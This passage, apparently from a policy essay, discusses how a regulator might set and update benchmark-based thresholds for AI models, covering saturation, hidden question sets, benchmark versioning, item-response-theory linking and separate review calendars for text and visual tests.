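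A delegated act could set the method and conditions for updating the threshold, and the AI Office could publish the resulting numbers. For instance, the act could set the threshold at 14 points below the best score on a named edition of an index. Providers could then predict most changes themselves. A provider might still argue in court that any number that determines its legal duties belongs in the act itself.

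### Changing the test while keeping the threshold

Harder questions are the natural response to saturation, but they can be too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 maths problems and lets each model spend up to $300 per problem. Software checks every proof, and no answers could leak because the problems were unsolved when chosen. Astra, the best model, solved two of them (3 per cent). The benchmark can't separate the other models, so it would be a poor basis for a threshold today.

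Hidden questions protect against leaks as long as providers can't see them. They are less useful for proving that a leak has happened, because hidden sets are usually small. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI had held out. The standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so chance could explain it. On Tier 4, the model solved 55 per cent of the held-out problems and 25 per cent of the others, and Epoch AI didn't consider that difference significant either. Outsiders also can't find mistakes in hidden questions, which is another reason to let independent experts inspect them.

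Numbered versions keep corrected scores separate from old ones. Epoch AI keeps the first version of FrontierMath available and publishes a list of the changes. A threshold must also name the version it applies to. OpenAI's launch table lists scores of 65.7 for Fable 5.1 and 61.2 for Astra on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Within days, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) put both at 53. A threshold of 60 would have covered both models on the old version and neither on the new one.

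A regulator can convert a threshold from one version of a benchmark to the next if the two versions share questions. Suppose it uses item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty on the same scale, and sets its threshold at an ability of 1.5. It then introduces a harder exam that includes 40 secret questions from the old one. The shared questions have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and −0.2 on the new scale. Because the questions haven't changed, the regulator subtracts 1.2 from the old threshold to get 0.3 on the new scale, so a model with an ability of 0.4 on the new exam is covered.

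This works only if the common questions stay secret. If they leak, they will be easier for newer models than the rest of the exam, and their average difficulty might appear to be −0.7. The regulator would then subtract 1.7 and set the threshold at −0.2, which would cover models that are too weak. The regulator should check whether all 40 questions have shifted by about the same amount, and drop any that have become unusually easy.

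Epoch AI's index links benchmarks through models tested on several of them, so the benchmarks don't have to share questions. This makes it easier to add a benchmark from another organisation. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the method has most of the limitations of the benchmarks it uses, so a leaked benchmark can still raise a model's place on the scale.

The demand scales that Burden and colleagues recommend don't require old and new tests to share questions or models, because raters grade each question separately. A regulator can therefore replace every question and keep a threshold of 4.0, if new raters grade as the old ones did. If a new AI model replaces GPT-4o as the rater, it should first regrade a sample of old questions. The scale also needs new levels above 5. Burden and colleagues designed their approach to stay relevant for about two years. Most benchmarks don't last that long,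 but the approach still requires a planned revision.

Numbered versions and fresh hidden questions may be enough for a relative threshold. A fixed threshold also needs either questions shared by the old and new tests or a scale that rates the demands of each question. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a score of 75 on the new test means the same as 75 on the old one.

### Separate calendars for separate modalities

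Text benchmarks have saturated faster than many tests of vision. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham judges that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind reasoning in text, though it is improving quickly. His colleagues laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored about 40 per cent. The test was informal and lacked a strong human baseline, but it shows that a team can still make a useful visual benchmark cheaply.

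If a regulator revised all its thresholds together, it would have to replace image tests that still separated models or keep text tests that no longer did. A delay in finding a good video benchmark could also postpone the revision of the text threshold.

Reviewing thresholds for image tasks less often wouldn't be safe either. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find small items on a screen, OpenAI reports 76.9 per cent for Sol and 92.7 per cent for Astra. On a test of reading printed string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84. Models can therefore go from failing a visual task to doing it well between two scheduled reviews.

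Each modality should have a deadline for reviewing its test and conditions that trigger an earlier review. The regulator could review a test at once if the top models' scores differ by less than the test's margin of error, if auditors find errors in more than a set share of its questions, or if scores on hidden and public questions diverge. A text test might need review every six months, while a reliable speech test might last a year.

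If a new text threshold applies in January and a new image threshold in July, a multimodal model could leave the class in January and return in July without any change to its weights. The regulator can prevent this by keeping a model in the class until it has fallen below the current threshold in every modality that originally qualified it.
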